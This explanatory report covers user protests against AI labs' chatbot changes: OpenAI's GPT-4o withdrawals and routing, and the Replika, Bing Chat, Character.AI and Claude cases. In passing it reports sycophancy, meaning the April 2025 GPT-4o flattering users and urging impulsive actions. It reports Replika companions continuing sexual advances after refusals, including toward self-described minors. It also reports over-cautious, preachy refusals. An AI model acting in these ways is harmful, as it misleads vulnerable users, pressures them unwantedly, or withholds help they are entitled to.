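# User Backlash and AI Labs' Ability to Make Chatbots Safer

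## What can a lab change in a chatbot's behaviour, and what can users do about it?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is an online service built on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce fitting replies. The companies that build these models, usually called AI labs, keep changing them after release. To reduce harm, a lab may make a model less flattering, stop it from playing romantic roles with teenagers, or withdraw it entirely. Users sometimes object in large numbers, through posts, petitions, complaints and cancelled subscriptions. This collective opposition is usually called a "backlash". A "concession" is whatever the company then gives the protesters, from restoring the old behaviour to making a promise about the next version.

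These changes reach a very large audience, since 1 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Users have protested repeatedly. The best-known protests were over GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in 2025, brought back within days and retired in 2026. In November 2026, users were objecting to the loss of a later model and calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior, according to Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026).

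Many such disputes have little to do with safety. A lab makes a safety-motivated behaviour change when it changes how a deployed model (one in public use) acts, or who may use it, at least partly to reduce harm.

### How a lab alters a model in service

The deepest change a lab can make is to train the model further, which adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that make it up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Engineers first train a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published account of how its models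 should behave), and whether users like it. The balance among the signals shapes the model's dispositions, its stable tendencies to act in certain ways. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind in GPT-4o's first year, all under the same name.

Labs often make safety changes by retraining a model. In October 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, then its fast everyday model, to detect signs of mental distress, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

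A lab can also change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model's weights, by rewriting the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the service places before every conversation and does not display in the chat. Anthropic's *System prompts* publishes one version of the core text for its Claude apps and explains that the company updates these instructions periodically. The updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which developers use a model in their own software. A new system prompt is quick to install. In January 2026, OpenAI used this method to make GPT-5.2 Instant's personality more conversational.

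A lab can change which model answers by routing messages between models. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, one that works through intermediate steps before replying, whichever model the user had picked. The head of ChatGPT confirmed later that month that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner could therefore lose that manner in an emotional conversation, where it mattered most to them, even though GPT-4o had not changed.

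Labs can also limit features and who may use them. In early 2026 OpenAI shortened the time its reasoning models spend on a question, and in May it removed canvas, an editing workspace, from its GPT-5.5 models. Age is the most important limit for safety. By January 2026 ChatGPT was estimating in most markets whether a user was under 18. OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid romantic roleplay with users ChatGPT estimates are under 18, and to avoid presenting itself to them as a substitute for real relationships.

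Finally, a lab can retire a model from its app while still letting developers use it. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, it made no change to the API. Some customers also get legacy access, meaning they can keep using an older model after a newer one becomes the default. OpenAI offers this to organisations for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

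### Hosted models and public weights

ChatGPT and Claude are hosted models, which means they run on machines the company controls and the weights are never on the user's phone or laptop. Once a company switches users to a new version, their next messages go to that version, and they can't put off the update as they might with a word processor. In April 2025, OpenAI took two days to move ChatGPT to a new version of GPT-4o. Labs sometimes stagger a change by subscription plan or run an A/B test, in which they give different versions to different groups of users and compare their behaviour, but the lab decides who is in which group.

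A lab can restore an earlier model nearly as fast if it has kept the old weights. The full return to the previous GPT-4o, a few days later, took about 24 hours. A lab under pressure can therefore rarely claim that restoring an old model is technically impossible, though it can still object on grounds of cost or harm.

When a model's weights are public, anyone with a copy and adequate hardware can keep using it for as long as they like, whatever the lab later decides. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for people who want to run a model on their own infrastructure. GPT-4o's weights have stayed private, so its supporters cannot do this. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, described a proposal that one supporter posted in October 2026, asking OpenAI to release the weights as an archive, but not the training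 data, methods or internal tools. The proposal's author compared this to keeping the finished dish without demanding the recipe, and complained that OpenAI treats the model as too outdated to serve and too valuable to let go. However, a lab that publishes weights cannot later withdraw or correct a harmful disposition in the copies.

The API is a middle option. Developers can often choose a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of a model, but the lab hosts the snapshots and can switch them off. OpenAI scheduled the earliest GPT-4o snapshot, from May 2024, to end on 23 October 2026. ChatGPT's later GPT-4o had no fixed snapshot. Developers could use it only under a rolling label, chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI removed on 17 February 2026. When Wu wrote in August, the newest fixed snapshot still dated from November 2024, so even a technically able user who moved to the API could not get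 back the version people had used in 2025.

### Safety, cost or both

Labs change models for many reasons, and judging a protest depends partly on knowing the reason for the change. The October 2025 retraining to handle users' distress appears to have been a safety change. Cost is harder to identify as a motive. OpenAI has attributed several retirements to the models' limited usage and its wish to serve newer models better, which is at least partly a decision about how to allocate computing power. It attributed shorter thinking times to users' preference for faster answers, but shorter thinking also uses less computing power, so outsiders can't separate the two motives.

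Mixed cases are common because labs often release several changes at once. The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol brought tighter formatting, fewer factual errors, an effort slider and new restrictions for under-18s, and it coincided with wider access for free users. A user who found the model colder that week could not have known which change was responsible. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that better replacements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It did not cite harm as a reason, although it had elsewhere presented GPT-5's lower level of "unhealthy" emotional reliance, relative to GPT-4o, as an improvement.

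As Wu points out, users typically can't see the configuration behind a chatbot's reply. A shorter or cooler reply may come from new weights, a new system prompt, a different model behind the same label, less thinking time, or chance, since the same prompt can produce different answers. Sometimes the lab loses track too. When OpenAI lowered two of its thinking-time settings on 10 January 2026, it also lowered a third, Extended, by mistake, and did not restore it until 4 February. Anyone who complained in those weeks that the model had become worse at hard questions was describing a real change.

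Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that some users in August 2025 believed the new automatic switching was sending their questions to cheaper, less capable models. It advised labs to give users control or, where they can't, to show which model is answering. OpenAI said it would start displaying the model in use, but this doesn't tell users why the lab sent their message to that model. Labs have reasons to be vague about their motives, since "safety" sounds better than "savings" and admitting that the old model did harm may invite lawsuits. Protesters can therefore reasonably doubt a stated safety reason, even when it is true.

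### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of what people do when a product or an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain in the hope of a remedy, which he called voice. Loyalty affects this choice, since people who care about the organisation will put up with more before leaving. A firm can tell from exit that something is wrong, but not what. It can learn the details from complaints, but complaining takes effort and the firm can ignore it.

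Customers tend to complain more when leaving is difficult, because those without a good substitute can't simply switch. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) modelled complaint and response as an informal bargain between a firm and its customers. The model predicts more complaints in concentrated markets, where a few firms hold most of the trade. The researchers tested it on tweets to major US airlines, which became more frequent as service got worse. But if customers cannot leave at all, the firm loses nothing by ignoring them and they may stop complaining, so protest is probably loudest where leaving is difficult but possible.

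Chatbots fit that description oddly, because how hard it is to leave depends on the user. Cancelling a subscription takes a minute and rival services are plentiful, so someone who wants help with a spreadsheet can switch easily. Leaving is much harder for a user with an attachment, an emotional bond with one particular model that makes its alteration feel like a loss. Such a user wants the old model, but no competitor sells it and leaving does not bring it back. Wu makes the same point about working habits, arguing that other models are no real alternative if practices built up over months with one model do not carry over. Stored conversations and custom settings make leaving harder still. Legacy access lets users leave the new model without leaving the product, which may be why firms offer it when a protest starts.

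### A scale of concessions

Companies respond to user protests in different ways, and phrases such as "the company backed down" are too vague to distinguish them. Suppose a lab trains its chatbot to refuse romantic roleplay and users protest. Six outcomes are possible, ranging from the largest concession to none.

| Outcome | What the lab does in the roleplay case |
|---|---|
| Full reversal | It restores the old behaviour for everyone who had it |
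| Partial reversal | It restores a milder form, or drops some of the new refusals and keeps others |
| Delay | It keeps the plan and moves the date |
| Option for some users | It lets a group, such as subscribers or verified adults, keep the old behaviour |
| Promise only | It changes nothing now and undertakes to do better, for example with a warmer tone in the next version |
| No concession | It proceeds as planned |

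Real cases can fit more than one grade. When canvas disappeared from GPT-5.5, paying users could still use it through older models for a limited time. That is an option for some users, but once it expires it looks like a delay, so each grade needs a date. When a lab makes several concessions at once, the largest determines the grade.

The grade also doesn't show why a company made a change. In February 2026, OpenAI restored the Extended thinking setting while the Standard setting stayed lower. This looks like a partial reversal, but the company described it as fixing an error. A protest can be credited with a concession only if there is some sign that the company was responding to it, such as a statement or timing that suggests a link.

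### Protests that correct and protests that block

A large concession is not always bad for safety. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model much more sycophantic: it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of truth or their own interests. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said before launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test, in which users appeared to like it.

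The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. Over the first weekend it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began the full rollback on Monday. Users' complaints helped to remove an unsafe disposition that had passed the company's own tests.

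Three months later users were protesting again, this time to get GPT-4o back. In one post that Platformer quoted, which had 10,000 upvotes on Reddit, a user credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. The two waves of protest would have looked much alike to a lab, since in both many people, some of them distressed, said that the new version was worse than the old. A lab cannot tell from the number of complaints which kind of protest it is facing. The April episode also shows that popularity can mislead, because the people who first tried the flattering version were content with it, and contented users do not write in. A lab that always gave way to protests would keep any harmful trait that people enjoy, though ignoring every protest would have left the April update running.

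## What did OpenAI concede to GPT-4o's users, and when?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it within days, but only for paying users. It removed the model again in February 2026 and has not brought it back. Between the two removals, the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, made GPT-4o's users a series of promises, and the exact wording of each mattered a good deal.

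### The first removal, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 and made it the default for everyone logged in to ChatGPT. As GPT-5 reached each account, eight older models disappeared from it, including GPT-4o, which by Wu's count had been the default for 451 days. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that there was no transition period and that old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI had given 20 days' warning before retiring GPT-4 that April, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

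Altman took questions on Reddit the next day, and pleas for GPT-4o were the biggest recurring theme. One user wrote that "GPT-5 is wearing the skin of my dead friend", according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. Altman replied that OpenAI was working on something. Around noon Pacific time, he said that subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, would get GPT-4o back and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". OpenAI relied on that condition, attached to its first concession, when it retired the model six months later.

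Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that besides losing GPT-4o, users also complained about losing control over which model answered them, and others said they had cancelled. Altman admitted that the component choosing between GPT-5's models had been down for part of the rollout, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" than it was. He also said OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits, and promised to double Plus users' GPT-5 limits.

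By 11 August, subscribers could turn on GPT-4o through a setting for legacy models. On 12 August, OpenAI put it back in the model menu by default for all paying users. It also restored o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behind a toggle, but limited GPT-4.5 to the expensive Pro plan because that model uses a lot of computing power. Free users, by far the larger group, did not get GPT-4o back.

Altman made the best-known promise about GPT-4o the same day: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice," as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, went a little further in an interview with The Verge that techyes reposted, committing to tell people when and how any retirement would happen, "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans". Neither man said how many days' notice users would get.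 Platformer reported that Altman had by then called the sudden removal a mistake because users depended on the old models in their work.

Three days later OpenAI changed GPT-5 itself. Users had found it too reserved and professional, so OpenAI gave it a warmer default personality, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question" or a brief mention of the user's circumstances. The company reported that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy over the earlier personality. This partial reversal brought back some of GPT-4o's manner in a milder form, and free users received it too.

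In a smaller dispute, OpenAI also postponed the retirement of Standard Voice Mode, the older of ChatGPT's two voice modes. It had given 30 days' notice of the retirement at the GPT-5 launch. On 9 September, just after the 30 days ran out, it announced that the mode would stay for the time being, and it set no new retirement date. OpenAI had learned from feedback that the mode was "special to some folks", and it wanted to address their complaints about the replacement first.

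### The routing dispute

After GPT-4o returned to the menu, users who selected it could still get answers from another model. OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would route sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and this routing overrode the user's choice. Complaints grew as people noticed the change, and Turley confirmed it on 27 September. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI live blog* collected complaints from the following weeks. Users described replies that suddenly became shorter and less nuanced, and others thought the label on the screen did not match the model they were getting.

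OpenAI revised the routing on 3 October but did not drop it. It had just retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle distress, and it reported that this faster model now did as well on such conversations as GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model. OpenAI wrote that sensitive parts of a conversation would now go to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen the automatic setting or any non-reasoning model. GPT-4o is a non-reasoning model, so its users were still switched to another model at those moments, although the new substitute replied faster. The change therefore did not meet the protesters' demand that their choice of model should stand. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

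### Altman's promises of October 2025

On 14 October Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health and would now relax the restrictions. He promised a new version within weeks, with a personality that could be closer to what people had liked in GPT-4o. He added that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults from December.

Two weeks later, on 28 October, OpenAI streamed a question session, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tried to take the most upvoted questions first, but so many were about GPT-4o that Altman remarked on it and skipped some. Asked whether adults could keep the model permanently, he said that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o" but would not promise to keep it until the heat death of the universe. When he repeated that there were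 no such plans, he added the word "currently". He also hoped users would understand why OpenAI did not consider the model healthy for minors.

He defended the aim of routing but conceded that OpenAI had handled and communicated the change badly. He said that people in a fragile psychiatric state could get worse while using GPT-4o, and that OpenAI could not yet reliably tell them, or minors, from everyone else. Once it had age verification and could recognise a real crisis, he said, other adults would get more freedom. When a viewer asked whether adults would get legacy models back without rerouting, he answered "Yes". (The published transcript has "rewriting", almost certainly a mishearing.) He rejected the idea of letting users sign a waiver to opt out of the safety rules altogether, but said that age-verified adults would have a lot of flexibility.

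In the same hour, Altman also committed to keeping GPT-4.5, which one subscriber called the best model on the market for writing, until OpenAI had a model that was "a huge step forward in writing". Pachocki expected one in 2026. Altman also committed to releasing a more permissive mode for adults in December. He said only that OpenAI might someday publish the weights of old models such as the original GPT-4, as "museum artifacts".

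Tom's Guide reported Altman's answer on GPT-4o's future under the heading "ChatGPT-4o isn't going anywhere", which was much firmer than what he had said. Nine days later, an OpenAI staff member who posts as roon wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". The post was later deleted, but Wu quotes it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, describing it as more conversational and offering a wider set of preset tones, including Friendly and Quirky. This was presumably the version Altman had promised in October. Users could keep choosing GPT-5 for three months to compare the two. On 19 December OpenAI added separate controls for ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

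Also in November, OpenAI emailed API customers that the rolling label chatgpt-4o-latest would end in mid-February. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the date applied only to the API and that OpenAI had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

### The second removal, early 2026

That schedule came on 29 January 2026, three months after Altman said he had no plans to retire the model. OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days. It now said it had restored the model in August because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation, and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It wrote that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the improvements they wanted were in place. On this account, the restoration had delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. OpenAI also promised fewer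 unnecessary refusals, fewer "overly cautious or preachy" replies, and continued work on a version for adults, which had missed its December date.

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% daily use met the condition Altman had set in his first Reddit reply. But free users could not select GPT-4o, so its share among people who could must have been higher. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users the previous August, and 0.1% of them would be 700,000, although fewer people would have used it on any one day.

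Users got 15 days' notice, compared with none in August. Whether that is "plenty of notice" is a matter of opinion, but it is hard to reconcile with Turley's comparison to the API. Under the API policy that OpenAI published in late 2026, generally available models get at least six months' notice, and specialised variants, such as chat versions, get at least three. OpenAI's example of notice for preview models, which it advises businesses not to depend on, is two weeks.

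Users again organised quickly. PiunikaWeb reported in February that a revived petition to keep GPT-4o had passed 13,000 signatures, and that people on Reddit were calling the short notice a "gut-punch". Some users were planning street demonstrations at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities on 4 and 6 February, with a last round on 11 and 12 February. Posts tagged #keep4o reached their highest level in the eight months that Wu tracked. This time OpenAI kept to its retirement date. The day before, The Decoder wrote in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) that the model was going "likely for good".

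OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5. The only exception was for organisations on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, which could use GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that customers configure for a particular task), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Everyone else could reopen their old conversations, but a newer model would continue them. On 17 February OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API, a day later than VentureBeat had reported.

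Altman's "Yes" on rerouting had changed nothing for GPT-4o's users. OpenAI's release notes from the livestream to the end of January list no setting that let adults opt out of the routing of sensitive conversations. On 11 December, OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to a reasoning model, and said this was to give them more choice. But that routing was a separate system meant to improve answers, and GPT-4o's users were on paid plans.

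### Retirements since February 2026

Some users had settled on GPT-5.1 as a substitute for GPT-4o, but OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release and less than four weeks after retiring GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models that OpenAI had said incorporated feedback from GPT-4o users.

OpenAI came closer to keeping its promise to make its models less preachy. GPT-5.3 Instant, released on 3 March, was meant to cut unnecessary dead ends, caveats and declarative phrasing, and the company said the update directly reflected user feedback. On 16 March it adjusted the model again to remove teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". OpenAI was now responding to the demand for warmth release by release, so users could get a friendlier model, but it would soon change.

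On 28 May, OpenAI announced that it would next retire GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on 27 June, with 30 days' notice, and o3 on 26 August, with 90 days' notice. Altman had tied GPT-4.5's future to the arrival of a much better writing model. Later models may well write better than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI did not mention writing in the notice and again cited limited usage.

OpenAI is now ending API access too. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the last two dated GPT-4o snapshots, from August and November 2024, would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, while OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six, although its policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI named GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. The company says some developers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, but that is of little use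 to someone who just wants to chat with GPT-4o.

The reprieve for Standard Voice has lasted longest. OpenAI introduced a new voice model, GPT-Live, in July 2026, and announced on 10 November that both Standard and Advanced Voice would end on 11 December. The company said nearly everyone who used voice in ChatGPT was already using GPT-Live (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*). Advanced Voice will still handle live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can.

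The argument that followed closely resembled the one over GPT-4o. OpenAI pointed to low usage, while users protested on Reddit and X. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* described the protesters as a small but very vocal group. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks OpenAI to keep the old mode alongside the new one, citing professional, educational and accessibility uses. As of late November, OpenAI had not changed the date or the 23 December retirement of GPT-5.6, according to KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT Voice Modes Retire 11 December* (2026).

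The table sets out what users asked for from August 2025 onwards and where each matter stood in early December 2026.

| Demand | OpenAI's response | Date of response | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring GPT-4o back to ChatGPT | Restored it for paying users only | Promised 8 August 2025, complete by 12 August | No. OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026 |
| Give warning before any removal | Altman promised "plenty of notice" | 12 August 2025 | Used once, for 15 days' notice |
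| Make GPT-5 warmer | Warmer default personality, then tone presets and warmth controls | 15 August, 12 November and 19 December 2025 | In part. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have gone, and OpenAI has reset the tone in later models |
| Keep Standard Voice | Postponed its retirement with no new date | 9 September 2025 | Until 11 December 2026 |
| Stop rerouting chats away from the chosen model | Sent them to a faster substitute; Altman later said adults would get legacy models without rerouting | 3 and 28 October 2025 | No. GPT-4o left ChatGPT without a recorded opt-out |
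| Keep GPT-4o permanently | "No plans to sunset 4o", with no lasting promise | 28 October 2025 | No. Notice of retirement came three months later |
| Loosen restrictions for adults | Altman promised an adult mode in December 2025 | 14 and 28 October 2025 | OpenAI missed the date and was still working on it in January 2026 |
| Keep GPT-4.5 | Altman promised to keep it until a much better writing model existed | 28 October 2025 | No. OpenAI retired it on 27 June 2026, citing limited usage |
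| Cancel the February 2026 retirement | None for individual users; organisations kept GPT-4o in Custom GPTs until 3 April | 13 February 2026 | The retirement stands |
| Keep GPT-4o in the API | No change "at this time" | 29 January 2026 | In part. chatgpt-4o-latest ended on 17 February 2026, and the last snapshots end on 14 January 2027 |

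## What happened when other chatbots were restricted?

In February 2023, two and a half years before OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the companies behind Replika and Bing Chat restricted their chatbots. Both faced protests and eased the restrictions within weeks. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025 and did not ease that restriction.

### Replika's erotic role-play

The San Francisco company Luka runs Replika, an app in which each user creates a virtual companion and treats it as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. In March 2023 Luka claimed 2 million users, including 250,000 who paid, according to a Reuters report (Tong, 2023). Users who paid $69.99 a year could make the companion a romantic partner, and for many, this included sexual conversation, known as erotic role-play.

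At the start of February 2023, Luka installed filters to stop this. Companions that had readily joined in now changed the subject or wrote, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Luka gave no warning and did not mention the change in its update notes, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*.

Luka's founder and chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, gave safety as the main reason. In a podcast interview that month, The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, she said that about 90% of what a Replika wrote had once come from scripts and stored replies, and only 10% from AI. By 2023 AI was generating about 90%, which made the conversations much harder for Luka to understand or control. She also had a business reason. She had never wanted to build an adult product, and she feared that users who did want one would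 push the app toward becoming one and drive others away. Luka had at first disallowed sexual conversations, around 2018, but relented after users wrote that disability or bereavement had left them without any other intimacy.

Many accounts instead link the change to an emergency order that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued against Luka on 2 February. The *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cited press tests in which Replika gave children wholly unsuitable replies, and found that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. The Garante told Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and Luka complied by blocking the app there. The order did not cover users elsewhere or call for the removal of erotic role-play.

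Kuyda told Reuters that neither the Italian order nor investors had anything to do with the filters, and said on the podcast that "no one pressured us at all". The timing of later events partly supports her account. Luka restored erotic role-play for existing users in March, while the Italian order was still in force. The authority did not suspend the order until June, on conditions that included age checks and a way to report inappropriate content. If Luka had removed the feature because of the order, it probably would not have restored the feature so soon.

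However, Luka gave the regulator a different explanation. On 31 March, it asked the authority to lift the order and listed the steps it had taken in response, which included restricting sexual conversations to people who were already users on 1 February, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had just presented the same arrangement to its customers as giving something back. Kuyda also conceded on the podcast that growing scrutiny of AI had played a part. The order therefore did not force Luka to act, but bad publicity about minors and sexual content probably influenced both the company and the regulator. Luka was motivated by safety as well as concern about what kind of app Replika was becoming.

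Users flooded Google's app store with one-star reviews, looked for ways around the filters and wrote farewells to companions they considered "lobotomized". A moderator of the Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had "married" his Replika, told Reuters that she was "a shell of her former self". The share of negative posts on the forum rose from 13% to 38% after the update, according to a study reported in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

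Users had good reason to feel misled. Kuyda said Luka had "never promised any adult content", but the company had run advertisements offering "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". Artem Rodichev, its former head of AI, told Reuters that Luka emphasized sexual content more once it saw that this brought in subscriptions. Kuyda disputed this. Other users had complained in reviews that their companions kept making sexual advances after they said no. Motherboard reported that some of these reviewers said they had told the app they were underage.

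Kuyda recalled an earlier outcry, when Luka took away users' ability to choose a profile picture for their Replika. People were almost as vocal then, she said, and also left many one-star reviews. After that experience, Luka might well have expected this protest to pass too.

On 12 February Kuyda wrote that the filters were "here to stay", in a statement quoted by the blogger giovanh (2023). But on 24 March, about seven weeks after the change and six days after the Reuters report, she announced that users who had joined before 1 February, and only those users, could switch back to the earlier version of their companion. The only way to make up for their loss, she wrote, was "to give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Luka planned a separate app for romantic relationships, with advice from psychologists.

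Butterworth switched his companion, Lily Rose, back at three in the morning and found her as keen as ever. Kuyda said on the Saturday, a day after the offer, that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched, according to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. The final share may have been higher. Even 2% of 2 million users would be 40,000 people.

The filters stayed on for everyone who joined later, at least for the next few months. In May Luka told the Italian authority that sexually explicit content was still off for new users, and in June it promised to allow none in Italy when the app reopened there. Kuyda had mentioned a "small revenue dip" in February. *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) reports that by July the company claimed 500,000 paying subscribers, twice its March figure. The dispute evidently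 did not ruin the business, though the growth may have had little to do with either decision.

Restoring erotic role-play according to when users joined was a fair way to compensate those who had lost it, but it protected children poorly. Based on the Garante's findings, all of these users had joined while Replika was not checking ages. Luka disagreed, saying that its mobile app already had an age gate and that adult content was behind a paywall. The Garante eventually fined Luka €5 million for breaches that included the missing checks. It also found that the company's newer age checks were still deficient in several respects, as it announced in *AI* (2025).

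### Bing Chat's conversation limits

Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine with selected users in February 2023. Within about a week, people were publishing long exchanges in which it sounded angry, frightened or confused. Prakash (2023) described an exchange where it told a Washington Post journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry". On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has some hard daily and session turn limits* defined a turn as one question and one reply.

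Microsoft said it limited session length because very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, a problem its internal tests had not typically revealed. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so forcing a fresh start removes whatever confused it. The limit also ends long conversations in which nothing has gone wrong.

Testers complained on social media. Many asked for longer chats, to search more effectively and to get more out of talking to the chatbot. Microsoft replied within days that it intended to bring back longer chats and was working out how to do so responsibly. As a first step, it allowed six turns per conversation and 60 a day.

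Microsoft raised Bing Chat's daily limit again on 24 February, to 100 turns, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). By 8 March users could have 10 turns per conversation and 120 a day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). The limits then rose to 15 and 150, and by the end of the month Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) reported limits of 20 and 200. Microsoft had quadrupled both limits in six weeks. It also announced a setting that would let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies.

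This was a partial reversal, and Microsoft openly linked it to users' requests. It might have raised the limits anyway, since it described the public test as a way to find unusual cases and improve the product, so the complaints may have affected how quickly the limits rose more than whether they rose. Conversations were still limited at the end of March, but they could run much longer than under Microsoft's first limit.

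### Character.AI and under-18s

Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters, from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities, and talk to them. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with the characters, starting on 25 November. Edwards (2025) reported in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* that several families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides. Lawmakers were also pressing it to act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025).

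Character.AI immediately limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce that limit to zero over the next four weeks, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. This gave teenagers some time to finish a story or say goodbye to a character, which Replika's users did not have.

Before the ban, Character.AI had already restricted romantic conversations and started telling users how long they had spent on the platform. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the number of under-18 users fell noticeably after these steps, so the company had fewer teenage users to lose by the time of the ban. Some teenagers may have left because the product had become less appealing. Others may have claimed to be adults, which would also lower the recorded number of minors.

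The same uncertainty makes it hard to estimate what the ban achieved. Character.AI does not appear to have published figures for teenage use since November 2025, and a low count of known minors could mean that teenagers had stopped chatting or that they were getting past the age checks. Child-safety advocates praised the ban when it was announced, but the company's plan for verifying ages immediately raised doubts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

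There is much less public record of what the teenagers themselves did than of the Replika protest. They also had little bargaining power. The adults who spoke for young people in this dispute were mostly parents and campaigners who wanted stronger restrictions, and some of the parents were suing the company.

When the deadline came, Character.AI kept to its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, though adults could still use it. On 25 November it launched Stories, a format in which users create interactive fiction with their favourite characters (Silberling, 2025, *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*). The company had promised a separate product for teenagers and a four-week phase-out in its original announcement, so neither was a concession to protest, although both may have helped to prevent it.

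### Claude's reminders in long conversations

A smaller dispute, with weaker evidence, concerns Anthropic's Claude. In 2025 Anthropic began adding a "long conversation reminder" to some chats. Codependent AI, a site by people with AI companions, describes it as an instruction that Anthropic silently attaches to the user's message once a conversation passes a certain length or an automatic filter flags it. In the opinion article *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald complained that the reminder turned Claude from a collaborator into a critic partway through a conversation.

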